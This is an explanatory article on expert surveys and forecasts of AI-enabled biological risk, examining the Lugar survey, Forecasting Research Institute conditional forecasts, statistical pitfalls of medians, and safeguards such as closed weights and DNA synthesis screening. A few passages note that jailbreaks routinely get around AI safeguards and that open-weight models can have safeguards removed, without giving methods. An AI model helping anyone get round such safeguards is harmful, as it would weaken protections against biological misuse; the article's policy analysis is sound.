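# Surveys and Expert Forecasts of AI-Enabled Biological Risk and Safeguards

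## Why biological risk from AI is estimated by asking experts

Biorisk is the chance of serious harm from a biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. The term can include natural outbreaks, but the surveys and forecasts described here mainly concern agents that people release, by accident or on purpose. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could add to this risk because they can help people understand, plan and troubleshoot scientific work, and some of those people may intend harm. Several AI companies therefore test their models on biological tasks, and governments want to know how much danger the results imply.

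Nobody has data on epidemics caused with AI's help, so published estimates of the risk rest largely on judgement. Researchers ask specialists or forecasters questions and combine their answers. When researchers fix the questions and the rules for combining answers in advance, this is called structured expert elicitation.

### What the historical record and the tests leave open

Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that bioterrorist attacks have been very rare. The few known biological attacks have little in common. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American targets. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. During the Second World War, Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Only Japan's wartime attack caused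 an epidemic. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if a transmissible agent kills more than 10,000 people within three years, which excludes the anthrax letters.

An absence of attacks provides some evidence about the risk, but not much. Suppose eighty years pass without an attack that starts an epidemic. The probability of this is 79% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 30% if it is 1.5% a year. The outcome is less than three times as likely at the lower risk, so it can't settle which figure is right, even though they differ fivefold. There was also almost no AI during those years.

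Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that tests of a model on its own leave out the person using it. They want experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Their measure divides performance with the model by performance without it, so 1 means the model gave no help. Running such an experiment on a real weapon would be unethical, so researchers have to use harmless stand-in tasks, and success on those does not always predict success on a real weapon.

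Even a perfect uplift experiment would not measure how much AI raises biological risk. Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic becomes if AI lets 10% more science graduates complete a demanding virology task. The answer depends on how many of those people want to do harm, how many the police catch, and how often a release would spread, none of which a laboratory trial measures.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, ran into the same wall with a simple formula. They take the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack to be

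expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They judged the evidence for biology too thin to support any quantitative threshold. For cyberattacks, they could at least base the total on an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, and the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024.

Expert judgement fills gaps in the evidence on biological risk from AI. Morgan (2014), in *The use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that elicitation is not a cheap replacement for research and makes sense only where the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. Biorisk seems to meet this condition. Booker, in *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, says that experts may be the only source of information for long periods about another rare event, the failure of nuclear deterrence.

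Putting a probability on the risk is useful because companies and governments have to decide about safeguards, and they will act on some view of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. A written probability can at least be compared with other people's estimates, and eventually with events. Some people still reject the exercise altogether because they think human intentions are too complex to express as a percentage.

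### Who answers, and how researchers ask

Most of the answers come from three groups. Biosecurity experts specialise in preventing the misuse or accidental release of biological agents. They tend to know about past weapons programmes, controls and terrorist groups, though some have never worked in a laboratory. Virologists and other working biologists know what goes wrong in experiments and how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. Their training gives them no special insight into who might attack. Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They are practised at turning evidence into probabilities, but most have to learn the biology from briefings, and their records are mostly based on events much more common than epidemics.

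No group has expertise in the whole path from intention to epidemic. Experts also differ widely on how serious the AI threat is, according to a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, that Vaccaro and colleagues cite.

Researchers use five main methods, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

- A one-off survey shows how opinion in a group is spread on a given date, but not whether people would still disagree after hearing one another's reasons.
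- A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some stated event has happened; it shows how much respondents think the event matters, but not how likely they think it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and then how various AI capabilities would change it.
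- An elicited risk model splits the route to harm into parts and collects a number for each, which shows where disagreement about the total comes from but cannot reveal a route that the modeller left out. Righetti's model has six parameters, and six subject experts and five superforecasters supplied their own values.
- A Delphi study runs over several rounds, in which respondents see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own; it shows which disagreements survive, but agreement at the end is no proof that the group is right. Panels are often small. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 study, sought 8 to 20 specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and recruited partly by referral because many participants drop out of Delphi studies.
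- An interview brings out reasons that the researcher had not thought to ask about, but a handful of conversations cannot show how common a view is.

### Reading the numbers

In an invented example to illustrate the statistics, seven respondents each estimate the probability that at least one human-caused epidemic starts in a given year. From lowest to highest, their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 20%.

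The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the group, are 0.1% and 1.5%, and the distance between them is a common measure of disagreement. The mean, or ordinary average, is 3.2%, more than ten times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the last respondent's answer of 20%. If that respondent had said 2%, the mean would drop to about 0.7% and the median would not change. This is a good reason to report medians, although a median also discards a warning if the respondent with the extreme answer knows something the others don't.

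Small annual risks add up over time. If the chance of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, so the chance of at least one epidemic in the decade is about 3%. At 1.5% a year, that chance is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. Both results assume that the risk stays the same each year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next.

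Now suppose that the respondent who said 0.3% gives 1.5% on the assumption that AI models reach some stated level of skill by that year. The first figure is the baseline risk, the probability before any such assumption, and the second is a conditional probability. Together they constrain a third number. The baseline already includes the possibility that AI gets that good, so it cannot be smaller than the chance of the condition times the risk under it:

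baseline ≥ P(condition) × P(epidemic, given the condition).

A respondent who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI reaches that level can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching it. Anyone who gives those two answers and also expects AI to reach that level is being inconsistent. A conditional probability also differs from a causal effect, because a world with AI that skilled may be more dangerous, or better defended, for other reasons.

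### Forecasts before language models

The best-known early forecast came from Richard Lugar, a US senator who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) sent questionnaires to 132 experts on nonproliferation and national security and got 85 back. He left out officials then serving in the administration and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He asked about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", without specifying a number, and asked similar questions about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks.

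| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Mean, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year biological question, three put the chance below 4% and four put it at 97% or more. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reconstructed 651 individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably reflected differences between respondents. They also found about three times as many answers between 50% and 59% as in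 the range on either side, probably because many respondents wrote 50%, as people often do when they have no idea.

Lugar's report also put the combined risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. None of the survey questions covered this, and Booker and colleagues could not determine where the figures came from. Combining the medians as if the four kinds of attack were independent gives similar figures, 48% and 67%, but Lugar had ruled out that calculation because the risks are not independent.

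None of the attacks had happened by 2023, when Booker and colleagues were writing, and they call the experts' predictive performance poor. That is clearly right for the highest forecasts but seems too harsh for the median. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five, so a decade without an attack is weak evidence against a 20% forecast. Booker and colleagues calculate from the mean answer that there was a 72% chance of no biological attack in ten years. They reach a harsher conclusion by extending the five-year forecasts over twenty years, which assumes a constant risk that nobody in 2005 had endorsed. The absence of attacks counts most against the 32 of 79 experts who put the ten-year biological risk at 40% or above.

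Within weeks of the Lugar survey's publication, Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable (Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024). There may also be a selection effect, since people who worry about such attacks are more likely to make a career of studying them. Both explanations are plausible, but Lugar's data can't be used to test either because no group of generalists answered the same questions.

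Documents that cited the survey's numbers often left out the caveats. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and only 14 criticised its methods or results. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental organisation, ran a headline giving a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, although that figure covered all four kinds of attack. Another paper turned the chance of a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" into the chance of one on the United States. Twenty years later, Righetti still describes the experts as having estimated a 50% likelihood over five years.

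In December 2008, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction judged that a terrorist attack with such a weapon was more likely than not before the end of 2013, and that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use biological weapons than nuclear ones (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*). In early 2010, the commission was still predicting a transformative bioterrorist attack, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010). No attack on the scale Lugar asked about had occurred by the end of 2013 either. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, criticizes policymakers for treating the threat as imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be or what they could do.

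*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed bioweapons experts using the Delphi method, in which respondents learn how others answered. A planned review of the risks of certain biological research prompted the study. Boddie and colleagues argued that weighing the security risks of such research requires first judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how vulnerable legitimate research is to misuse, an assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty". The same four researchers later used the method to survey experts about government research that studies biological threats in order to defend against them. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (2017) concluded that this work was needed but required continued oversight, and that experts still had to decide which experiments nobody should do.

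Other researchers widened the pool of respondents with a 2007 survey of US life scientists and a 2022 forecasting tournament that included 14 questions on biorisk (described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). The tournament's forecasters also gave arguments for their numbers. Lugar's respondents gave only percentages, so when Booker and colleagues studied that survey two decades later, they could measure how much the respondents disagreed but not explain why.

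## How experts expect specific AI capabilities to change the risk

Lugar asked how likely an attack was, but not what would make one more or less likely. Conditional forecasts address that question. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts from the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters mentioned earlier, in what it called the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might help people use bioweapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of skill.

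The press reported this as a fivefold increase in the chance of a pandemic. Whether that is fair depends on what the institute asked the experts to assume, and on what a forecast made under an assumption can show about causes.

### The panel and the question

Some of the experts worked at biosecurity think tanks or had attended large workshops on AI and biosecurity. Others were faculty in leading molecular biology laboratories or belonged to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The superforecasters had built their records in geopolitical tournaments. Both groups answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

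Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. The group was therefore more mixed than the usual description "biosecurity experts" suggests, since 35 reported some laboratory expertise. More than three quarters had a doctorate. However, the sample was not random, and the selection effect that may have raised Lugar's figures could also be present here, particularly among those who came from workshops on AI and biosecurity. It is unclear whether the molecular biologists offset that effect.

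The outcome was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is ten times the one Righetti uses, so the two sets of probabilities are not directly comparable. An outbreak can kill 100,000 people in a single country, so calling the outcome a "pandemic" slightly changes the question.

In the institute's later follow-up with a different panel, "human-caused" covered accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as intentional releases, as Parry, Williams and colleagues explain in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. If the respondents in the 2025 study read the term the same way, part of their baseline had nothing to do with attackers. Suppose that a third of the 0.3% came from accidents that AI doesn't affect. The rest of the risk would then have to rise sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%, to bring the total to 1.5%.

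In each of thirteen scenarios, the experts assumed that language models had achieved a particular result on an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026, then forecast the risk of the same epidemic in 2028. Because each scenario specifies an evaluation result and a date, anyone can check afterwards whether it came true, which would be impossible with a condition like "if AI becomes very capable".

In the scenario that attracted the most attention, experts had to assume that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to TIME, safety specialists have long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. A model that is good at it might therefore remove an obstacle that ordinary reference material does not. Another scenario assumed strong performance on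 long-form questions about biological threats.

In the survey's section on safeguards, the institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10%, or 50%, of non-experts to make live influenza virus, an assumption much closer to actual harm.

### What the experts answered

Williams and colleagues found that the median expert put the baseline risk for the year at 0.3%, or about one in 330. The median expert thought the risk would rise to 1.5%, or about one in 67, if models matched the best team on the VCT, and gave the same figure for several other capabilities. The median was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

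The forecasts concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. If the forecasts are right, an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have differed if the institute had recruited other experts of the same kind, but not whether such experts are right.

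It is also easy to picture "the median expert" (or "the average expert", as TIME put it) as a person who said 0.3% and then changed the answer to 1.5%. There need not be any such person. Take three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Baseline | If models match the best team |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| C | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The median rises fivefold, although two of the three respondents think the test result makes no difference. The real panel was larger and probably less unusual than this example. But the ratio of two medians can still differ from the typical respondent's own ratio, which would be a better measure of how much experts think a capability matters.

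The median for the influenza scenario was slightly lower than the median for the VCT scenario, which seems odd because the influenza scenario ought to be more alarming. A model that answers troubleshooting questions well might enable a non-expert to make a virus, but the non-expert might still fail for lack of practice, equipment or patience. The influenza scenario removes that doubt because it assumes that half of non-experts can make the virus.

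The gap between 1.25% and 1.5% is small enough to be noise in a group of 46, but a good test score still changed these experts' estimates about as much as widespread success with a real pathogen. They may have been thinking of capabilities that go beyond influenza. They may also have treated the test score as evidence about AI in general, in which case the 1.5% is not really an estimate of the effect of troubleshooting advice.

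### What the fivefold increase compares

A respondent's baseline is a weighted average over the futures in which models get the stated result and the futures in which they don't:

baseline = P(pass) × risk if they pass + P(no pass) × risk if they don't.

Here "pass" means matching the best team of virologists by the date in the question. If someone gives a baseline risk of 0.3%, a risk of 1.5% after a pass, and a probability of a pass, those three numbers determine their estimate of the risk without a pass.

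| Chance of a pass | Implied risk without a pass | Risk with a pass, compared with risk without |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28% | 5.4 times |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 times |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 times |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 times |
| 20% | 0% | no finite ratio |

So the fivefold figure compares the risk in a future that has the capability with the respondent's overall estimate, which blends futures with and without it. Comparing those two futures directly would always show a larger increase, though the results would be nearly the same for a respondent who thought a pass very unlikely. Most participants expected a pass only after 2030, so the upper rows of the table are probably the relevant ones.

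The institute's scenarios specified the test result but left each respondent to imagine the other circumstances. This is a drawback when respondents think the result unlikely. For example, someone who expects AI to match the best virologists in the 2030s has to imagine that AI research has gone much faster than expected for this to happen in early 2026.

### Cause or signal

A conditional probability can differ from a causal effect. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but pushing the needle down has no effect on the weather. Statisticians write P(epidemic | pass) for the probability of an epidemic given a pass, and P(epidemic | do(pass)) for the probability if someone brings about the pass and changes nothing else except through its consequences.

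The institute's experts gave the first kind, which leaves much open. For example, two hypothetical experts could both put the chance of a pass at 10%, the risk after a pass at 1.5% and the risk without one at 0.17%, giving both a baseline of 0.3%.

One expert, a virologist, thinks that would-be attackers mostly fail because nobody tells them why their experiments went wrong, and that a model with expert troubleshooting skills would fix this. Another, a security analyst, thinks troubleshooting advice is useless to amateurs. But the analyst also thinks models will only get that good by 2026 if AI is advancing very fast, and that by 2028 that pace would have produced systems dangerous in ways the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) doesn't measure.

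The virologist and the analyst give identical answers to the survey but disagree about much of what a government might want to know. If developers reliably stopped their models from answering troubleshooting questions in virology, and nothing else about AI changed, the virologist would expect the risk to fall back to about 0.17%, while the analyst would still put it at 1.5%. If a company trained a narrow model that did well on the VCT and on nothing else, the virologist would be alarmed but the analyst would not.

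Conditional forecasts can also understate the harm that troubleshooting advice causes. Faster AI progress might bring better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks, so a respondent who takes a pass as a sign of such progress would give a lower forecast.

Respondents probably mixed the two kinds of reasoning, and there is some evidence for each. One reason to treat a VCT result as a signal of broader skill is that scores on different biology tests have been rising together. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 model did twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests, including one about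 cloning. Given this pattern, a sensible forecaster would treat a pass on the VCT as good evidence of broader skill, not just of skill at troubleshooting.

The same experts thought that safeguards would undo most of the added risk in the influenza scenario. This supports the causal reading, because someone who believed that AI-enabled non-experts pose no danger would have little reason to give that answer. But the support is limited to the influenza scenario, where the institute had told the experts to assume that AI had already given people the ability. In the VCT scenario, the experts had to judge for themselves whether a high score would give anyone any ability.

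To help separate these views, the institute could also have asked for the risk if a narrow model passed the VCT while all other AI stayed the same, and for the risk if AI advanced as fast as a pass implies but developers kept virology out of their models. Comparing each answer with the 1.5% would show how much of the increase each respondent attributes to the skill itself. These questions are strange, and some respondents would struggle with them, but they are no stranger than imagining a test result that one doesn't expect for years.

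Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that saying with confidence whether an AI system increases biorisk requires a sound threat model, meaning an account of how the system would lead to harm, and a robust way of testing it. Respondents can give a numerical conditional forecast without stating their threat model. Righetti, by contrast, starts from a stated change in how many science graduates could make a pathogen and plan an attack, then calculates the effect on the risk from lone attackers, so critics can see and dispute the causal claim.

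Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people in their follow-up panel to imagine that a randomised trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models, was repeated in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast probability of an epidemic in 2028 was 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded. It rose to 0.7% if 25% of those with a language model succeeded, against 5% of those with the internet alone, and to 1.3% at a success rate of 50%.

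A randomised trial measures the models' causal effect on the novices' performance. Estimating the risk of an epidemic from that result still requires a conditional forecast, so Parry and colleagues call the trial a "signal" of risk. But the forecast is conditioned on tasks much closer to what an attacker would have to do than answering a set of questions, so respondents have to assume less.

The follow-up panel's medians fit a simple model surprisingly well. Suppose that a share *s* of the baseline risk grows in proportion to novices' success and that the rest stays fixed, because it comes from accidents or from states with their own scientists. A fivefold rise in success then gives

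0.3% × (1 + 4*s*) = 0.7%, so *s* ≈ 0.33,

and a tenfold rise gives

0.3% × (1 + 9*s*) = 1.3%, so *s* ≈ 0.37.

The panel's answers roughly fit a model in which a third of the risk, or a little more, comes from people whom better laboratory skills would help. Two data points can't confirm that model, and nobody asked the respondents whether they thought of the risk that way, but it allows a rough comparison with the earlier study. Under this model, a risk of 1.5% would require about 60% of novices to succeed at the laboratory tasks, which is a lot to infer from an AI's answers to troubleshooting questions. Either the experts in the 2025 study took the VCT result as a sign of much wider progress, or they thought skill on the test would carry over to the laboratory far more easily than most people would now assume.

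### Have pandemics become five times more likely?

TIME, which had exclusive early access to the study, headlined its article "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict" and in the opening sentence compared the risk with what it had been "just a year ago". Experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the VCT. In April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, reported test results showing that leading models had already done so. On this reasoning, the risk is now 1.5%.

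The premise about the test holds up, although the dates are ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study describes the condition as results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026", while its newsletter describes an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. If "achieved" meant achieved for the first time, o3's pass in April 2025 came too early and was not the event the experts had in mind. The more natural reading requires only that models had the skill by early 2026, which they did, since o3 had shown it in April 2025.

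The inference from the pass to the 1.5% forecast is weaker. Experts who said "1.5% if they pass" should move to 1.5% after a pass only if they have learned nothing else relevant. But they also learned which AI had passed. An expert who had assumed that only a far more advanced system than o3 could match the best virologists might conclude that the test was easier, or less informative about danger, than it had seemed. The institute did not ask for the relevant probability, which is that of an epidemic given a pass and everything else we now know. The extra information could also make an expert more worried, because models reached the threshold years earlier than expected and improved on many other tests.

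Both figures are forecasts for 2028, so the survey gives no basis for a comparison with "a year ago." The 0.3% was not an estimate of the risk in 2024, and it already included some allowance for the chance that models would pass. Experts' knowledge of where AI is heading may have changed within a year, and a newly published test result can change it abruptly without changing the danger itself.

The claim that AI could *make* pandemics more likely is causal, but the experts' answers are compatible with the security analyst's view that troubleshooting advice adds nothing.

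Still, the headline is more defensible than these objections suggest. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile doesn't need to know whether a pass on the VCT causes danger or only indicates it. Even if the pass is only a sign of fast progress in AI generally, that progress has happened, and the ministry should prepare for a higher risk. The distinction matters mainly to people deciding what to do about the models. There is also a plausible mechanism by which the models could raise the risk. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio and co-author of the paper, told TIME that the expertise needed to cause a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people". The experts gave their figure before they knew the result, so they weren't exaggerating in response to alarming news. TIME also qualified its claim with "could", and told readers that very rare events are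 hard to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI.

This defence holds if experts did raise their forecasts as they had said they would. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same people again, and in the meantime the follow-up panel offers an indirect check. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial with novices, first approached the institute in August 2025, so Parry and colleagues must have surveyed their 77 respondents months after the VCT results came out. The median baseline forecast was again 0.3%, and three quarters of the respondents gave 1% or less. The baseline should have been near 1.5% if informed people had raised their forecasts to that level by then.

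The follow-up surveyed different people, some of whom may not have known about the VCT results. But the mix of groups is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the 2025 study. The follow-up's wording should, if anything, have raised its figure, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The most likely explanation is that a pass on the VCT impressed people much less once it had happened than when they had to imagine it. Experts did predict in early 2025 that they would see a fivefold higher risk after such a result, but there is little sign that experts as a group raised their estimates that much.

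## Which safeguards experts expect to reduce the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the risk with safeguards in place in the influenza scenario, where AI has enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the live virus. The experts thought two kinds of safeguard would together undo most of the increase in risk.

One measure was a package of safeguards on AI models. Respondents had to imagine a rule requiring frontier models, the most capable of their time, to be proprietary, along with protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its parameters, or weights, and users can only send it requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

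The other measure was nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. Respondents had to assume that major economies made these checks mandatory. When the study came out in 2025, no law required the companies to screen the sequences they received, as TIME noted.

### The forecasts with both measures

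Respondents forecast the risk with each measure on its own and with the two combined. The institute's summary states figures only for the combination.

| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk of a human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| 50% of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 50% can, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |
| 10% can, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | close to the baseline |

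Superforecasters also expected the measures to reduce the risk substantially.

In the 50% case, AI adds 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two measures take away 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 points. The share of the increase that they remove is therefore

0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89,

or about nine tenths. The total risk falls by only about two thirds, from one in 80 to one in 250, because most of the risk that remains was there before AI added anything. Both fractions are correct, but "nine tenths" sounds like near-safety and describes only the part that AI added.

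The nine tenths is also approximate, because subtracting medians has the same weakness as dividing them, which produced the fivefold figure. Here are three invented respondents whose medians match the real ones:

| Respondent | Baseline | 50% can make the virus | With both measures | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 71% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
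| C | 1% | 3% | 2% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

The medians suggest that the safeguards remove 89% of the increase, but no respondent in the table puts the share above 71%, and the typical respondent puts it at half. In the real panel, individual estimates could just as easily be higher than the medians suggest. Rounding also affects the result. If the 0.4% stands for anything between 0.35% and 0.45%, the share removed is between 84% and 95%.

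The safeguards would also affect people who never use AI. Mandatory screening would hinder an attacker who learned everything from textbooks, so it should lower the original 0.3% as well. If the two measures cut that part to 0.2%, AI would account for the other 0.2 points of the final 0.4%, and the safeguards would have stopped about 79% of the risk AI added, rather than 89%. The original risk would fall less if much of it comes from accidents, since neither measure would do much to prevent a leak from a licensed laboratory.

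### What the respondents had to imagine

In the scenario, respondents first assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus, and then that developers have put safeguards on the models. If those safeguards work, AI no longer enables half of non-experts to make it, so the second assumption partly cancels the first.

The premise makes most sense if it means that models have the skill and that people could use it without the safeguards, which block access to it. Most respondents probably read it this way. Someone who took the premise literally would assume that half of non-experts could still make the virus with the safeguards in place. They would then see no benefit in the model safeguards and would have to attribute nearly all of the reduction to screening.

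The effect of a ban on open weights also depends on its timing. A company can quickly add protection to a proprietary model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A ban would therefore do much less if it took effect after the dangerous skill had appeared in an open model. Respondents who imagined a late ban should have given higher risk estimates than those who imagined an early one.

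### Telling the measures apart

A government that can get only one of the two measures through its legislature needs to know what each does alone, and the combined forecast says very little about that. Suppose that model safeguards alone would remove a share *m* of the risk that AI adds, that screening alone would remove a share *s*, and that the two work independently. The risk that AI still adds with both in place is 0.1 points out of 0.95, so

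(1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*) = 0.1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Model safeguards alone remove | Screening alone removes | Risk with model safeguards only | Risk with screening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 1.16% | 0.41% |
| 50% | 79% | 0.78% | 0.50% |
| 68% | 68% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 88% | 10% | 0.41% | 1.16% |

All four rows give 0.4% with both measures. If the top row is right, a government could ignore AI models and concentrate on DNA companies, but if the bottom row is right, it should do the opposite. Assuming that the measures work independently is optimistic, because the people most able to get round one are probably also the most able to get round the other.

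The model package also combines two measures, closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. In this case, respondents judged the two together, so nobody can work out from their answers how much each contributes.

There is a decent reason to pair jailbreak protection with closed weights, since each probably does most of its good when the other is present. Jailbreak protection achieves little if users can turn to an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the same is true of closed weights if anyone can jailbreak the closed model. It may therefore not make sense to attribute a separate share of the benefit to each.

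The institute's key findings and abstract do not mention that the 0.4% forecast also assumed a ban on open-weight frontier models. The key findings list "anti-jailbreaking measures" and a legal requirement for screening, and the abstract mentions only "LLM safeguards". Someone who read only those lines would conclude that companies could reach 0.4% by hardening their chatbots while governments regulated DNA suppliers. The ban is the most contentious part of the package, and no company can impose it alone.

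Screening also combines different tasks, checking customers and checking sequences, and a company could do one well and the other poorly.

### How far the conditions hold in late 2026

None of the three conditions fully holds, and the condition that weights stay closed is the furthest from holding. Companies in both China and the United States publish the weights of highly capable models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. By his calculation, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither estimate is about biology, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

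Still, with a gap of that size, keeping the leading models closed delays open access to their capabilities by months rather than years. If a closed model became able to guide half of non-experts through making a virus, its safeguards would be the main obstacle only until an open model caught up. A rule in the United States alone would do little to change this while the strongest open-weight model comes from China.

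According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers consistently find ways around AI companies' safeguards against jailbreaks. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. The article also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

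How much this weakens the forecast depends on what respondents took "safeguards" to mean. Today's models don't meet the condition if respondents imagined protection that nearly always holds, but they may come close if respondents imagined a serious effort that stops most amateurs, who are the people the scenario is about. Some companies also limit who can use a model's biological capabilities, which doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic has kept protein design and other research biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model. In the United States such safeguards are mostly voluntary, and the Belfer Center at Harvard wants licensed private auditors to enforce them.

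Of these safeguards, DNA and RNA synthesis screening has changed the most. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen. ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, reports on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

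The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of those molecules, and verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

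The policy takes full effect in October 2027, in time for the year the experts were forecasting, but it binds only people who take federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the checks to the whole market, and NTI wants legislators to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The experts in the study had assumed a legal requirement across major economies, but the United States, the largest research funder among those economies, doesn't yet have one.

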